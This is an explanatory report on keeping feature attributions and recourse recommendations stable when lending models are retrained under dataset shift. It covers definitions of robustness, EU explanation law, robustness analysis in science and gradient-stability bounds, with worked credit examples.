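# Keeping Feature Explanations and Recourse Stable Under Dataset Shift

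## What goes wrong when a model is retrained after it has been explained?

Lenders, insurers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a policy or a benefit. Such a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets so that the formula's outputs match past outcomes as closely as possible. People who are turned down want to know why and what they could do about it, and researchers have built many methods for answering both questions. These methods usually describe one model at one moment, but organisations regularly replace their models, and an answer that was correct for the old model can be wrong for the new one.

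*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that refuses a woman a loan and tells her that her low salary was the main reason. She works to raise it. Meanwhile the bank updates its model, and the main reason against her becomes her credit score instead of her salary. When she applies again with a higher salary, it helps her much less than she had reason to expect.

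An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose the bank rates income and credit history from 0 to 10, and she has a 5 for each. The old model multiplies income by 4, adds the credit rating, and approves anyone who scores at least 29. She scores 25. One more point of income would bring her to 29, so the bank's advice is correct when given. The updated model swaps the weights, so it multiplies the credit rating by 4 and adds income. An auditor who compared the two models on her original application would find the same score of 25 and the same refusal. But with her new income she scores 26, and the bank refuses her again.

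### Attributions and counterfactuals

The statement that low income was the main reason is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input feature's influence on one prediction. Four methods recur in research on this problem.

The simplest method is the gradient, also called saliency, which is the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature. It measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. SmoothGrad adds small random noise to the applicant's features many times, takes the gradient each time, and averages the gradients to smooth out local jumps. LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving the closest copies the most weight. The formula's coefficients are the scores. SHAP starts from the model's average output over other applicants, reveals this applicant's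 features one at a time, and records how far each one moves the output, averaging over every order in which the features could be revealed. SHAP scores add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output.

The model in the invented example is linear, so the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME would all recover its weights. SHAP also needs the average applicant's ratings. If both are 6, the average score is 30, and SHAP splits the applicant's five-point shortfall from that average between her two features.

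| | Old model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Original application (income 5, credit 5) | 25, refusal | 25, refusal |
| Gradient (income, credit) | 4, 1 | 1, 4 |
| SHAP (income, credit) | −4, −1 | −1, −4 |
| Smallest single change that brings approval | income +1 | credit +1 |
| Score once income reaches 6 | 29, approval | 26, refusal |

Real models are rarely linear. Their gradients differ from one applicant to the next, LIME's explanation depends on how widely it scatters its copies, and the four methods can disagree about the same person. A later section covers measurements of how much each method's explanations shift when the model changes.

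The fourth row of the table gives a different kind of answer, a counterfactual explanation. This is a changed version of a person's features for which the model would give the desired outcome, in this case the same woman with an income of 6. It doesn't show how she could reach that income. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 28-year-old software engineer whose bank denies her a mortgage. She can ask what profile would have got her the loan, and she can ask what actions would have led her to that profile. The second question is harder because actions have side effects. If the applicant in the running example raises her income by changing jobs, she also resets her time with her current employer, and a model may count that against her. Answering the second question properly requires a causal model of how her circumstances affect one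 another, while the first requires only the bank's model.

In this report, recourse is a recommendation of changes a person can make to get a favourable decision. Methods for producing it generally search for the change that takes the least effort and flips the model's decision, an optimisation problem that a later section sets out. This search assumes that the model stays the same. Karimi and colleagues define the problem for "a fixed predictive model", and one of the definitions they collect from earlier work also has the person obtaining the outcome from a fixed model. In a footnote, they note a second common assumption, that the world is stationary, so actions that would have worked in the past will work if taken now. An applicant who is told to raise her salary needs time to do it, and both assumptions have to hold throughout that time.

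An explanation and a recommendation can fail separately. Explanation stability is how little the explanation of the same input changes when the model changes. A recommendation is valid if the model in force gives the desired outcome to a person who follows it. Suppose the updated model had kept the old weights but taken two points off everybody's score. Every attribution in the table would stay the same, with income still the main factor, but an income of 6 would now score 27 and be refused. Or suppose the weights did swap but she had raised her income to 9. The old explanation would be false of the new model, but she would still get the loan. Meyer and colleagues argue that an explanation which survives retraining is likely to remain actionable. The claim can't be much stronger than "likely", because an attribution doesn't show where the cut-off is.

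### Why the data move and the model follows

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used or retrained on. Statisticians classify it by what has changed: the applicants' features (x), the outcomes (y, here whether a borrower repays), or the relation between them.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of applicants' features, p(x), but not the probability of repayment given those features, p(y|x). For example, the bank might launch a phone app that attracts younger applicants with shorter credit histories, while a person with any given profile remains as likely to repay as before.

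In label shift, the distribution of outcomes, p(y), changes, but the distribution of features within each outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a recession might double the share of borrowers who default, while defaulters and repayers each have the same mix of profiles as before. The chance of default for a person with a given profile still goes up, because default has become more common overall.

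The relation between features and outcome, p(y|x), can also change, which researchers often call concept drift. For example, if interest rates rise and households on good salaries struggle with large variable-rate mortgages, a high income protects less against default than it did, and a long record of paying on time becomes the better predictor. This kind of change, which favours one feature over another, is the most natural explanation for the applicant's bad luck.

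A model's reliance on income may also change when what makes people repay has not. People with high incomes tend to have good credit scores, so two models can weight the two features quite differently and predict repayment about equally well. A modest change in who applies may be enough to make training produce one model instead of the other. The applicant cannot tell from outside whether her income actually came to matter less for repayment or the new model just weighted the features differently. In practice, the forms of shift also occur together. A recession, for example, changes who asks for loans, how many default, and why.

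Deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) respond to these changes by updating the model. A model fitted to borrowers from three years ago gets worse at predicting today's borrowers, so a lender that keeps it approves more loans that go bad and turns away more people who would have repaid. New repayment records also arrive all the time, and it would be wasteful not to use them. For the bank, the update that hurt the applicant was ordinary maintenance, and banning such updates outright would leave other people subject to decisions from an outdated model.

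A model can be retrained in two ways. Retraining, in the strict sense, means training a new model from scratch on new data. Fine-tuning means continuing to train the old model. Meyer and colleagues define it as starting from the old model's parameters and training on the new data until the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stops falling. The starting point matters for a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units with many parameters, because training from scratch usually begins from random values. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce different models. Meyer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which explanations changed when only the random start changed. Some of the difference between an old explanation and a new one may thus come from the random start rather than the data. Fine-tuning removes this source of difference, which is one reason Meyer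 and colleagues' mathematical analysis deals with fine-tuned models.

### What exactly has changed

Discussions of "robust explanations" often run together events that call for different remedies. The running example contains all of them.

The applicant's income may rise from 5 to 6 while the bank's model stays the same. A good explanation method should handle this change, and many researchers have studied whether two nearly identical people get nearly identical explanations, or whether someone can deliberately alter an input so that the explanation changes but the prediction does not. Meyer and colleagues note that the literature uses its terms inconsistently, and they reserve "robustness" for cases where the model is fixed and "stability" for cases where it changes.

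If the population changes and the bank keeps the same model, the model's predictions get worse on average. The applicant's gradient doesn't change, because it depends only on the model and her own features, so the explanation still describes the model accurately. SHAP is a partial exception because it compares her with an average. If the bank updates its comparison group and the group's average income rating rises from 6 to 8, her SHAP score for income goes from −4 to −12, although neither she nor the model has changed.

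When the bank then replaces the model, the explanation of the same application can change, and so can the decision on an application that follows the old advice exactly. A method that treats similar applicants alike under the old model doesn't guarantee against either change, because the comparison is between two models. Most of what follows concerns this case.

### What the law asks for

Two European Union laws give people a right to some explanation. The older, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right under Article 22 not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. Where the exception rests on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention,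 express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Court of Justice ruled in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) that credit scoring counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the result, so these rules cover credit scores even when one company computes the score and another refuses the customer.

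In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how much information is meaningful. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as a bad risk, but the information the scoring company then gave her indicated very good credit standing. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The national court could, however, find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result", which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

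The tense of that phrase shows that the judgment ties the explanation to the process that produced a past decision. The explanation is meant to let the person contest that decision. Article 15 also mentions the "envisaged consequences" of the processing, but this refers to consequences for the person and contains no promise about the next model.

Article 86 of the newer law, the EU's AI Act, covers decisions that a deployer makes based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page). A person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it,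 so it is likely to matter most where a human official makes the final decision and the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions does not apply.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the listed exceptions. But for Annex III systems, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed three sections of the Act until 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. So in December 2026 the right formally applies, but the rules that would classify the bank's model as high-risk do not. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the later date for the Annex III rules and has no separate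 entry for Article 86.

The Act will apply to systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The recital that explains this grace period does not mention retraining, so it leaves open whether a bank that refits the same kind of model to new data has changed its design.

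None of these provisions requires an explanation to stay valid, or the bank to warn the applicant that it might not. After the second refusal she can ask again, and if the GDPR's conditions are met, the bank must give her a new explanation, this time about her credit score. The bank would have met its legal duty both times, and each explanation would be accurate for the decision it concerned.

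## What does it mean to call an explanation robust?

If a bank went beyond the law and promised applicants robust explanations, the promise alone would commit it to very little. An explanation might hold for a new batch of repayment records but not in a recession. It might also hold only in the sense that income stays the main factor, even if income's score drops by half. Machine-learning researchers use the word loosely too. In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) point out that the term is missing from the indexes of three of the field's most influential textbooks, and that surveys tend to cover one kind of robustness each. They propose a single definition to fit all the kinds.

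### The definition

In everyday speech, we call a single thing robust, such as a person with a resilient immune system or a coffee machine that rarely breaks. Freiesleben and Grote argue that we must specify both what should hold steady, which they call the robustness target, and what will change, which they call the robustness modifier. For the refused applicant, the target could be the explanation of her application, and the modifier could be the data the bank uses to train its model.

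They also treat robustness as a causal notion, using the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. The applicant's explanation is robust to a rise in interest rates if a rise would barely change it, even if rates never rise.

A target is only trivially robust to a modifier that cannot affect it, as the bank's explanations are to the colour of its logo. Robustness is more interesting when the modifier can affect the target but some changes to the modifier leave the target roughly the same. One therefore has to specify which changes count, and these form the domain. Because targets rarely stay exactly the same, one also has to specify how much change in the target is acceptable, which is the tolerance. A high tolerance makes robustness easy to achieve. Freiesleben and Grote would set a lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical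 decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M, in domain D and with tolerance α, if and only if

for all m ∈ D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here m is one state of the modifier, and "m ∈ D" means that m belongs to the domain. The tolerance α is a number, zero or larger. The distance function d measures how far apart two values of the target are. The expression do(M = m), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets M to m rather than observing that M already equals m. T | do(M = m) is the value the target would have after that intervention, and the formula compares it with the value T has now.

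Whether an analyst sets a change in the data or finds it in past records can matter in practice. Suppose a bank finds that its explanations changed most in the years when its data changed most. If it also bought new training software in those years, it cannot tell from its records which of the two changed the explanations. An analyst can find out by changing the data while keeping the software the same.

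### A worked example

In this invented example, the applicant's attribution vector, the list of scores for her features, is 0.80 for income and 0.20 for credit history. The bank uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and sets the tolerance at 0.1. Its domain contains three shifts in the training data, and for each one the bank trains a new model and explains the same application again.

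| Shift in the training data | New scores (income, credit) | Distance from the old scores | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phone app brings in younger applicants | 0.77, 0.24 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Another year of repayment records arrives | 0.71, 0.20 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Interest rates rise sharply | 0.62, 0.44 | 0.30 | No |

The explanation is not robust in this domain. The formula begins with "for all", so one failure is enough to break robustness, however unlikely a sharp rise in rates may be. If the bank drops the interest-rate shift from the domain, the same explanation becomes robust, but only because the bank is claiming less, since the model hasn't improved. The applicant then has no assurance if rates rise before she reapplies.

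Freiesleben and Grote leave the choice of domain to the user, who should ask which changes might occur and which worst case needs a guarantee. They don't think a domain that includes every possible change makes much sense, at least for performance, because every model does badly on some data.

Whether an explanation counts as robust depends as much on the choice of distance as on the choice of domain. Income still has the higher score after the rate rise, so the sentence "low income was the main reason" stays true under all three shifts. If the bank had set d to 0 whenever the top feature stays the same and to 1 whenever it changes, the explanation would have been robust to all of them. For an applicant whose scores are nearly tied, the geometric distance is more lenient. A move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) covers a distance of about 0.03, well within the tolerance, but it changes her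 main reason. Checking a claim of robustness therefore requires knowing which distance the bank used.

The example also leaves out the random start of training. If two runs on unchanged data give vectors 0.12 apart, the explanation fails a tolerance of 0.1 before any shift has happened. Freiesleben and Grote describe T and M as random variables, but they don't specify how d should handle this spread. An analyst can use the same random start every time or average over many runs, and the choice may change whether the explanation counts as robust.

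### Does the definition need causation?

Freiesleben and Grote raise an objection to the causal part of their own account. For a given model, a formula determines the applicant's gradient from her features, and a formula's inputs don't cause its output, just as nine doesn't cause its square root to be three.

They reply that models run on physical machines, so people who test a model are experimenting on a physical system, not just analysing a function. They add that a purely functional relationship can still be described causally, although this is more complicated than necessary. They argue that only a causal analysis makes sense when there are causal dependencies beyond the function.

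The point about physical machines is fairly weak, since the distances in the table would be the same if someone worked them out on paper. The concession about the sledgehammer is more helpful. In the table, the bank picks a data set, runs its training program with a fixed random start and reads off the scores, so "do" only means feeding in different data. It means more when the modifier is something out in the world, such as interest rates. A rise in rates changes who applies and who repays. It may also lead the bank to tighten its criteria, which changes the data again because a bank observes repayment only from people it has lent to. Predicting the resulting data set is a causal problem, and if the bank gets it wrong, it will test its explanations against the wrong shifts.

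### Targets and modifiers in the pipeline

Freiesleben and Grote identify the possible targets and modifiers by going through the machine-learning pipeline, the steps of building and using a model. Developers first conceptualise the task by deciding what to predict, from which features, how to measure them and how to count errors. A bank, for example, decides whether a default means one missed payment or three. The developers then collect data, sometimes adding altered copies of it, and split it into training data for fitting models, validation data for choosing the settings that training does not adjust, and test data for estimating the finished model's error. Next they train several candidate models and select one. Finally they deploy it to make predictions about live cases, often with explanations for the people affected.

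Anything in the pipeline can be a target or a modifier, but a modifier must come before its target, since otherwise changing it would never affect the target. Training data can therefore be a modifier for an explanation, but an explanation can be a modifier for training data only if the bank goes through the pipeline more than once. The explanation it gives in 2026 may change what applicants do, their records may enter the training data of 2028, and the 2028 model will produce new explanations. The rule still holds because the 2026 explanation comes before the 2028 data, but a pipeline drawn as a single line from task to deployment doesn't show this feedback. Freiesleben and Grote do mention it, citing work by König and colleagues on recourse recommendations that cause dataset shift.

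Most robustness research takes a model's performance in deployment as the target and the deployment distribution, the mix of cases the model encounters in use, as the modifier. Several well-known kinds of robustness share this target and modifier and differ only in what causes the distribution to change. In a natural distribution shift, the environment changes without anyone intending to harm the model. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model for diabetic eye disease that matched certified specialists during training but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand because the lighting was poor. In an adversarial attack, an opponent chooses a change that will cause an error, for example by adding noise too faint for a person to see, so that the model confidently classifies a mole as a malignant tumour. In performativity, the model's own predictions cause the shift. Freiesleben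 and Grote's example is a loan default model that treats different groups fairly at first. Applicants who are more privileged learn to game it, and after a few months it assigns marginalised groups higher interest rates.

In shortcut learning, the modifier is instead the sampling of the data. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that happens to predict the outcome in the sample but not in the wider population. For instance, if most of the positive cases in a set of COVID X-rays are women, a model may treat the shape of the pelvis as a sign of the disease. It can then fail on new patients even though they come from the same population as the sample.

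Freiesleben and Grote illustrate label shift with later COVID variants that less often caused a dry cough or loss of smell. Label shift assumes that infected people's symptoms stay the same, so their example is closer to concept drift.

The target can also be a single prediction, with the person's features as the modifier. The developers of a model that predicts acute kidney failure up to 48 hours ahead altered the weights of diagnostic markers to check that the output responded to clinically meaningful information. Fairness auditors, by contrast, alter gender or ethnicity to check that the prediction stays the same. Robustness therefore isn't always desirable. For example, a loan decision should not stay the same regardless of the applicant's income.

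When the target is an explanation, the literature that Freiesleben and Grote review covers several modifiers. Small or even constant changes to an image can greatly alter a saliency explanation, and changing an explanation method's settings can also alter its results. Someone who controls the model can make LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods give almost any explanation by changing the model's behaviour only where there are no data. LIME is vulnerable to this because many of its altered copies may not resemble any real applicant, so the explanation changes while decisions about real applicants do not. Overall feature importance scores also differ between models that perform equally well. In one experiment, some saliency maps hardly depended on the specifics of the model. Freiesleben and Grote consider this an unwelcome kind of robustness, because an explanation that doesn't depend on the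 model cannot explain it.

Their survey presents retraining mainly as a remedy, one of the ways developers protect a model's performance against natural shift and the most common response to performativity. But for a person who holds an explanation of the old model, retraining is the change that the explanation has to withstand. Their definition can accommodate both cases because performance and explanation are different targets. A bank therefore cannot just aim for "a robust system", since keeping its predictions accurate may make its explanations less stable.

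*Machine Learning Robustness* (2024) keeps the domain and the tolerance from Freiesleben and Grote's account, but fixes predictive performance as the target and counts only deterioration against a model. Freiesleben and Grote use a distance, so with a tolerance of three percentage points, a model whose accuracy rises from 90% to 96% after a shift would fail their test even though it has improved. Explanations do need a two-sided measure, because a higher score for income is neither better nor worse than a lower one. A later section examines Freiesleben and Grote's argument that robustness does not reduce to generalisation or other neighbouring concepts, and Hornischer's proof, in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (2026), that robustness and trustworthiness cannot have four attractive properties together without becoming trivial.

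### Testing and improving

An auditor tests robustness by keeping the model fixed and varying the deployment data, which is the modifier. If a COVID classifier does equally well on images from several makes of X-ray machine, clinics that use those machines have more reason to trust it. If it does not, its developers have to train a new model using what Freiesleben and Grote call amelioration strategies, which are modelling choices that work better than the default ones under given deployment conditions. One example is adding copies of the training images with altered backgrounds. When developers compare these strategies, the modifier is the modelling choice, and they hold the deployment data constant.

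This division needs some adjustment when the target is an explanation and the bank retrains. The auditor can't hold the model fixed, because the audit examines what happens when the model is replaced. The auditor can, however, hold the training procedure fixed: the type of model, the algorithm and its settings. The auditor runs this procedure on the original data and on each shifted data set, then compares the explanations, as in the worked example. To improve the result, developers change the procedure, perhaps by strengthening weight decay (a penalty on large parameters during training), and repeat the whole comparison. A bank that promises stable explanations is therefore also promising to keep training its models the same way.

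Testing can prove that an explanation is robust only when the domain is a short list of shifts. If the bank wants to cover every shift up to a certain size, a single failed test can still show that the explanation is not robust, but proving that it is robust requires a mathematical bound on how far the explanation can move.

### Robustness analysis in science

Philosophers of science had been writing about robustness for decades before machine learning took up the word, and they usually mean agreement between different ways of reaching the same result. The biologist Richard Levins started the discussion in 1966. Population biologists have no complete theory from which to derive their models, so every model contains simplifications they know to be false. To find out which results depend on those simplifications, Levins proposed building several models with different simplifications and keeping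 the results they all imply.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, shows how this works with models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, prey multiply at a rate r and predators die at a rate m, while a measures how readily predators catch prey and b measures how efficiently they turn their catch into offspring. The two populations cycle endlessly around averages of r/a predators and m/(ab) prey, a ratio of rb/m predators per prey animal. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m. Both changes reduce rb/m, so prey increase relative to predators. Biologists call this the Volterra principle.

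If a modeller adds a limit on how many prey the habitat can support, the endless cycles disappear, but the principle still holds. It also holds if predators can eat only so much. Weisberg's next step is to look for the structure that the models share and to state that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will favour the prey wherever that structure exists in nature. The last step is to find out which conditions would break this connection.

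William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, had defined the practice more generally in a 1981 paper that Soler, Trizio and colleagues reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012). His definition covers instruments, experiments and senses as well as models. He supports it by calculating that n independent methods, each with probability p of failing, all fail together with probability pⁿ. If three such methods each fail one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. The calculation depends on independence, and Wimsatt warned of "illusory robustness", where investigators wrongly assume that their methods are independent.

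Levins's critics Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued that models sharing a core assumption aren't independent, and that if all of them are false, the result they share may be false too. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, report general agreement that the practice cannot confirm a result without empirical support for the models' assumptions.

Independence may also be the wrong requirement. Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that a new test is useful when it rules out a rival explanation that earlier tests did not. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jittering in water. Pollen from other plants also jittered, so the unusual shape of the first grains was not the cause. Powdered minerals jittered too, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. The experiments were nearly identical in most respects,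 and each was useful because of the one thing that differed. Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that this account has limits when the tests are models instead of experiments.

Freiesleben and Grote depart from this tradition because machine-learning developers work differently. Developers usually test one model on many data sets, whereas Levins had many models of one phenomenon. They care more about whether the model predicts well than about whether its structure matches the world. Neural networks are also so opaque that it is hard to find a structure that several of them share. When developers do have several good models, they tend to merge them into one predictor instead of studying what they share. The closest scientific practice is what Houkes and colleagues call parameter robustness analysis, in which a researcher varies the settings of a single model but not its structure.

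The stability of explanations under retraining falls somewhere between the two. A bank uses one model at a time, but over the years it produces a series of models of the same thing, and comparing their explanations looks a good deal like Levins's method. Suppose ten successive models all rank income first. Concluding that income matters most for repayment would carry the support for one notion of robustness over to another, which Woodward (2006) warns against in *Some varieties of robustness*. The ten models probably share an architecture and much of their data, so their agreement may be illusory in Wimsatt's sense. On Schupbach's view, the agreement does rule out the possibility that income came first by a fluke of one training run. But it can't rule out the possibility that income was standing in for something else, such as a secure job, in all ten data sets. The agreement can still be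 useful to an applicant who mainly wants to know whether the next model will rank income first.

### Choosing the words

Freiesleben and Grote use "robust" for explanations that stay stable under changes to either the applicant's data or the model itself, whereas Meyer and colleagues use it only for changes to the data. This difference can mislead readers, because a proof that an explanation method is "robust" may cover only small changes to the input and not retraining.

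From here on, "explanation stability" keeps its earlier meaning and applies only when the model changes. It comes in degrees, so an explanation that changes by 0.05 is more stable than one that changes by 0.09. "Robust" has Freiesleben and Grote's wider sense. It is a yes-or-no verdict that makes sense only with a specified target, modifier, domain and tolerance. "Robustness analysis" refers only to the scientific practice.

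The same terms apply to recommendations, where the target is the model's decision about a person who has followed the advice. The distance is 0 if the decision stays favourable and 1 if it does not, and the tolerance is zero. In the earlier example, the advice to raise income to 6 was not robust to the swap of weights. Advice to raise it to 9 would have been robust, but the person would have had to gain four points of income instead of one.

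## Why does a change in the training data change an explanation?

Meyer and colleagues prove a limit on how much gradient explanations can change when a bank fine-tunes its old model on new data. They first limit how much a change in the data can alter the model's parameters, and then how much that change in the parameters can alter the gradient at an applicant's features.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to minimize the loss, which measures the model's error. New records change the loss, so the minimum moves. If the loss rises steeply around the minimum, the minimum moves only a little, but if the loss is nearly flat there, even a small change in the data can move it a long way. Weight decay makes the loss steeper around the minimum by adding a penalty that rises in every direction away from zero.

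### Measuring the size of a shift

Meyer and colleagues measure the distance between two datasets by pairing each old record with a new one. They add up the distances within the pairs and choose the pairing that makes the total smallest:

d(D₁, D₂) = min over pairings of Σ ‖xᵢ − x′ᵢ‖

Here D₁ and D₂ are the old and new datasets, xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the feature lists of an old record and its partner, and the bars stand for Euclidean distance. They call this the Hungarian distance, after the Hungarian algorithm for matching problems.

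Suppose the old data contain three applicants whose ratings for income and credit history are (5, 5), (3, 6) and (8, 4), and the new data contain (8, 5), (5, 6) and (3, 6). Pairing them in that order gives a total distance of about 10.4. The best pairing matches (5, 5) with (5, 6), (3, 6) with (3, 6), and (8, 4) with (8, 5), for a total distance of 2.

The formula for d adds up the distances, but the proof in Meyer and colleagues' appendix uses the average distance per pair, which is 0.67 in this example. In a large dataset where 10,000 applicants each move by 0.01, the sum is 100 and the average is 0.01. The theorem still holds with the sum, because a sum of distances is never smaller than their average, but the limit on the parameters becomes 100 times looser here. From here on, d means the average.

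### From the data to the parameters

Let θ₁ be the parameters that minimise the loss on the old data and θ₂ the parameters that minimise it on the new data. Both losses include the weight decay penalty γ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the parameter vector. The proof compares the two models on the new data.

The old model cannot do much worse on the new data than on the old if the records have barely moved. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the old model's loss, the most that the loss on a record can change per unit of change in that record. Moving the records by d on average then raises the average loss by at most L·d. Writing ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ for the loss on the old and new data,

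ℓ₂(θ₁) ≤ ℓ₁(θ₁) + L·d

The next step turns this limit on height into a limit on distance. At the new lowest point θ₂ the slope of the loss is zero, so close to that point the height depends on how sharply the landscape bends upwards. A second-order expansion, which treats the valley as an exact bowl, gives

ℓ₂(θ₁) = ℓ₂(θ₂) + ½(θ₁ − θ₂)ᵀH(θ₁ − θ₂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along a set of perpendicular directions, and the smallest eigenvalue corresponds to the flattest direction. The last term is therefore at least half the smallest eigenvalue times ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

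The penalty γ‖θ‖² adds 2γ to every eigenvalue. If the loss without the penalty never bends downwards, the lowest eigenvalue is at least 2γ, even in directions where the data give training no reason to prefer one setting over another. Putting the pieces together gives γ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖² ≤ L·d + ℓ₁(θ₁) − ℓ₂(θ₂), and taking square roots gives the first theorem:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L·d/γ) + C, where C = √((ℓ₁(θ₁) − ℓ₂(θ₂))/γ)

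Meyer and colleagues call C a small problem-dependent constant, and expect it to be close to zero when the model can fit both datasets about equally well. But C contains γ, so it grows when the bank weakens weight decay. If the new data are harder to fit than the old, the difference under the root is negative and C can be dropped. If they are easier to fit, reversing the argument shows that C is at most √(L′·d/γ), where L′ is the new model's Lipschitz constant. In both cases C goes to zero as the shift does, provided γ stays fixed.

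### From the parameters to the explanation

Some models' gradients react more strongly than others' to the same change in parameters. To measure this, Meyer and colleagues define the gradient-parameter Lipschitz constant, here written K. They take every model on the straight line between θ₁ and θ₂, work out how fast its gradient explanations change as its parameters change, and average over those models and over the applicants. Adding up the small changes along the line gives

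average change in the gradient ≤ K·‖θ₂ − θ₁‖

Since this is an average over applicants, a small value doesn't guarantee that every applicant's explanation is stable. If the explanations of 99 out of 100 applicants stay the same and the other applicant's changes by 1, the average change is only 0.01.

K is hard to analyse for neural networks in general, so their second theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the features and passes it through an activation function, a fixed curve that lets the network represent more than straight lines. The network then forms a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The gradient for income is a sum over the hidden units. Each unit contributes the weight from income to the unit, times the slope of the activation function at the unit's weighted sum, times the weight from the unit to the output.

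A change in a weight alters this product in two ways. It changes the product directly, by an amount that depends on the size of the other weight. It can also push the unit to a different place on the activation curve, where the slope is different. The theorem has one term for each effect:

K ≤ ‖θ‖ + β·φ(θ)

β is the maximum curvature of the activation function, the fastest rate at which its slope can change. φ(θ) is the path norm. To calculate it, one multiplies the two weights on each path from a feature through a hidden unit to the output, squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root. In the theorem, both ‖θ‖ and φ(θ) are averages over the models between the old one and the new one.

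The popular activation function ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and returns positive inputs unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a sharp corner. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU whose corner is rounder when β is lower. ReLU corresponds to an infinite β, for which the theorem gives no limit on how much explanations can change, though a limit may still exist.

The proof also seems to contain a counting mistake. Some terms occur once for every feature, but the final sum includes them only once. Correcting this multiplies the limit by at most the square root of the number of features, which is about 4.8 for a 23-feature credit dataset that Meyer and colleagues use. The weights and β keep the same roles.

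The two theorems together give

average change in the gradient ≤ (‖θ‖ + β·φ(θ)) × (√(L·d/γ) + C)

A larger shift allows a larger change in the explanation, but a shift four times as large only doubles the square root. Stronger weight decay (a higher γ) lowers the square root and also shrinks the weights, which lowers the first bracket. With a smaller Lipschitz constant L, the old model's loss changes less when the records change, so the old parameters remain nearly optimal. A smoother activation function lowers β, so the slopes inside the network change less when the weights change.

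In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the domain is every dataset within distance d of the old one, and the right-hand side is a tolerance the bank could promise. If C is negligible and the other factors stay the same, halving the tolerance means reducing d to a quarter of its value.

### A model whose gradient is its parameter

Ridge regression is a linear model trained with squared error and weight decay. With a single feature, its gradient is its only parameter, so the explanation changes by exactly as much as the parameter does.

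Suppose a bank predicts whether borrowers repay (y = 1) or default (y = −1) from one feature x, which is 1 for a high income and −1 for a low one. Nine borrowers in ten fit the pattern that high earners repay and low earners default. The model's output is θx, and the bank approves anyone whose output is positive. Minimising the average of (y − θx)² plus γθ² gives

θ = E[xy] / (E[x²] + γ)

where E means the average over the data. Here E[xy] is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and E[x²] is 1.

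The bank then switches to a less reliable source of income data, which shifts each value of x up or down by 0.5 at random. The noise is unrelated to repayment, so E[xy] stays at 0.8, but E[x²] rises to 1.25.

| | No weight decay (γ = 0) | Weight decay (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient before the shift | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Gradient after the shift | 0.64 | 0.356 |
| Absolute change | 0.16 | 0.044 |
| Relative change | 20% | 11% |
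| Average squared error before the shift | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Weight decay makes the absolute change 3.6 times smaller. A factor of 2 comes from shrinkage, because the gradient started half as large, so the same percentage change in it is also half as large. The remaining factor of 1.8 is a real reduction in the relative change. A bank that reported only the absolute change would be counting both factors as improved stability. It could bring the absolute change close to zero by making γ very large, but income's score would also be close to zero and the explanation would be useless.

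The squared error rises from 0.36 to 0.52, because outputs of 0.4 and −0.4 are further from the true values of 1 and −1. The approvals don't change, because they depend only on the sign of the output, and all four models in the table classify 90% of borrowers correctly. This fits Meyer and colleagues' broader point that a modelling choice can change explanations substantially without visibly affecting accuracy.

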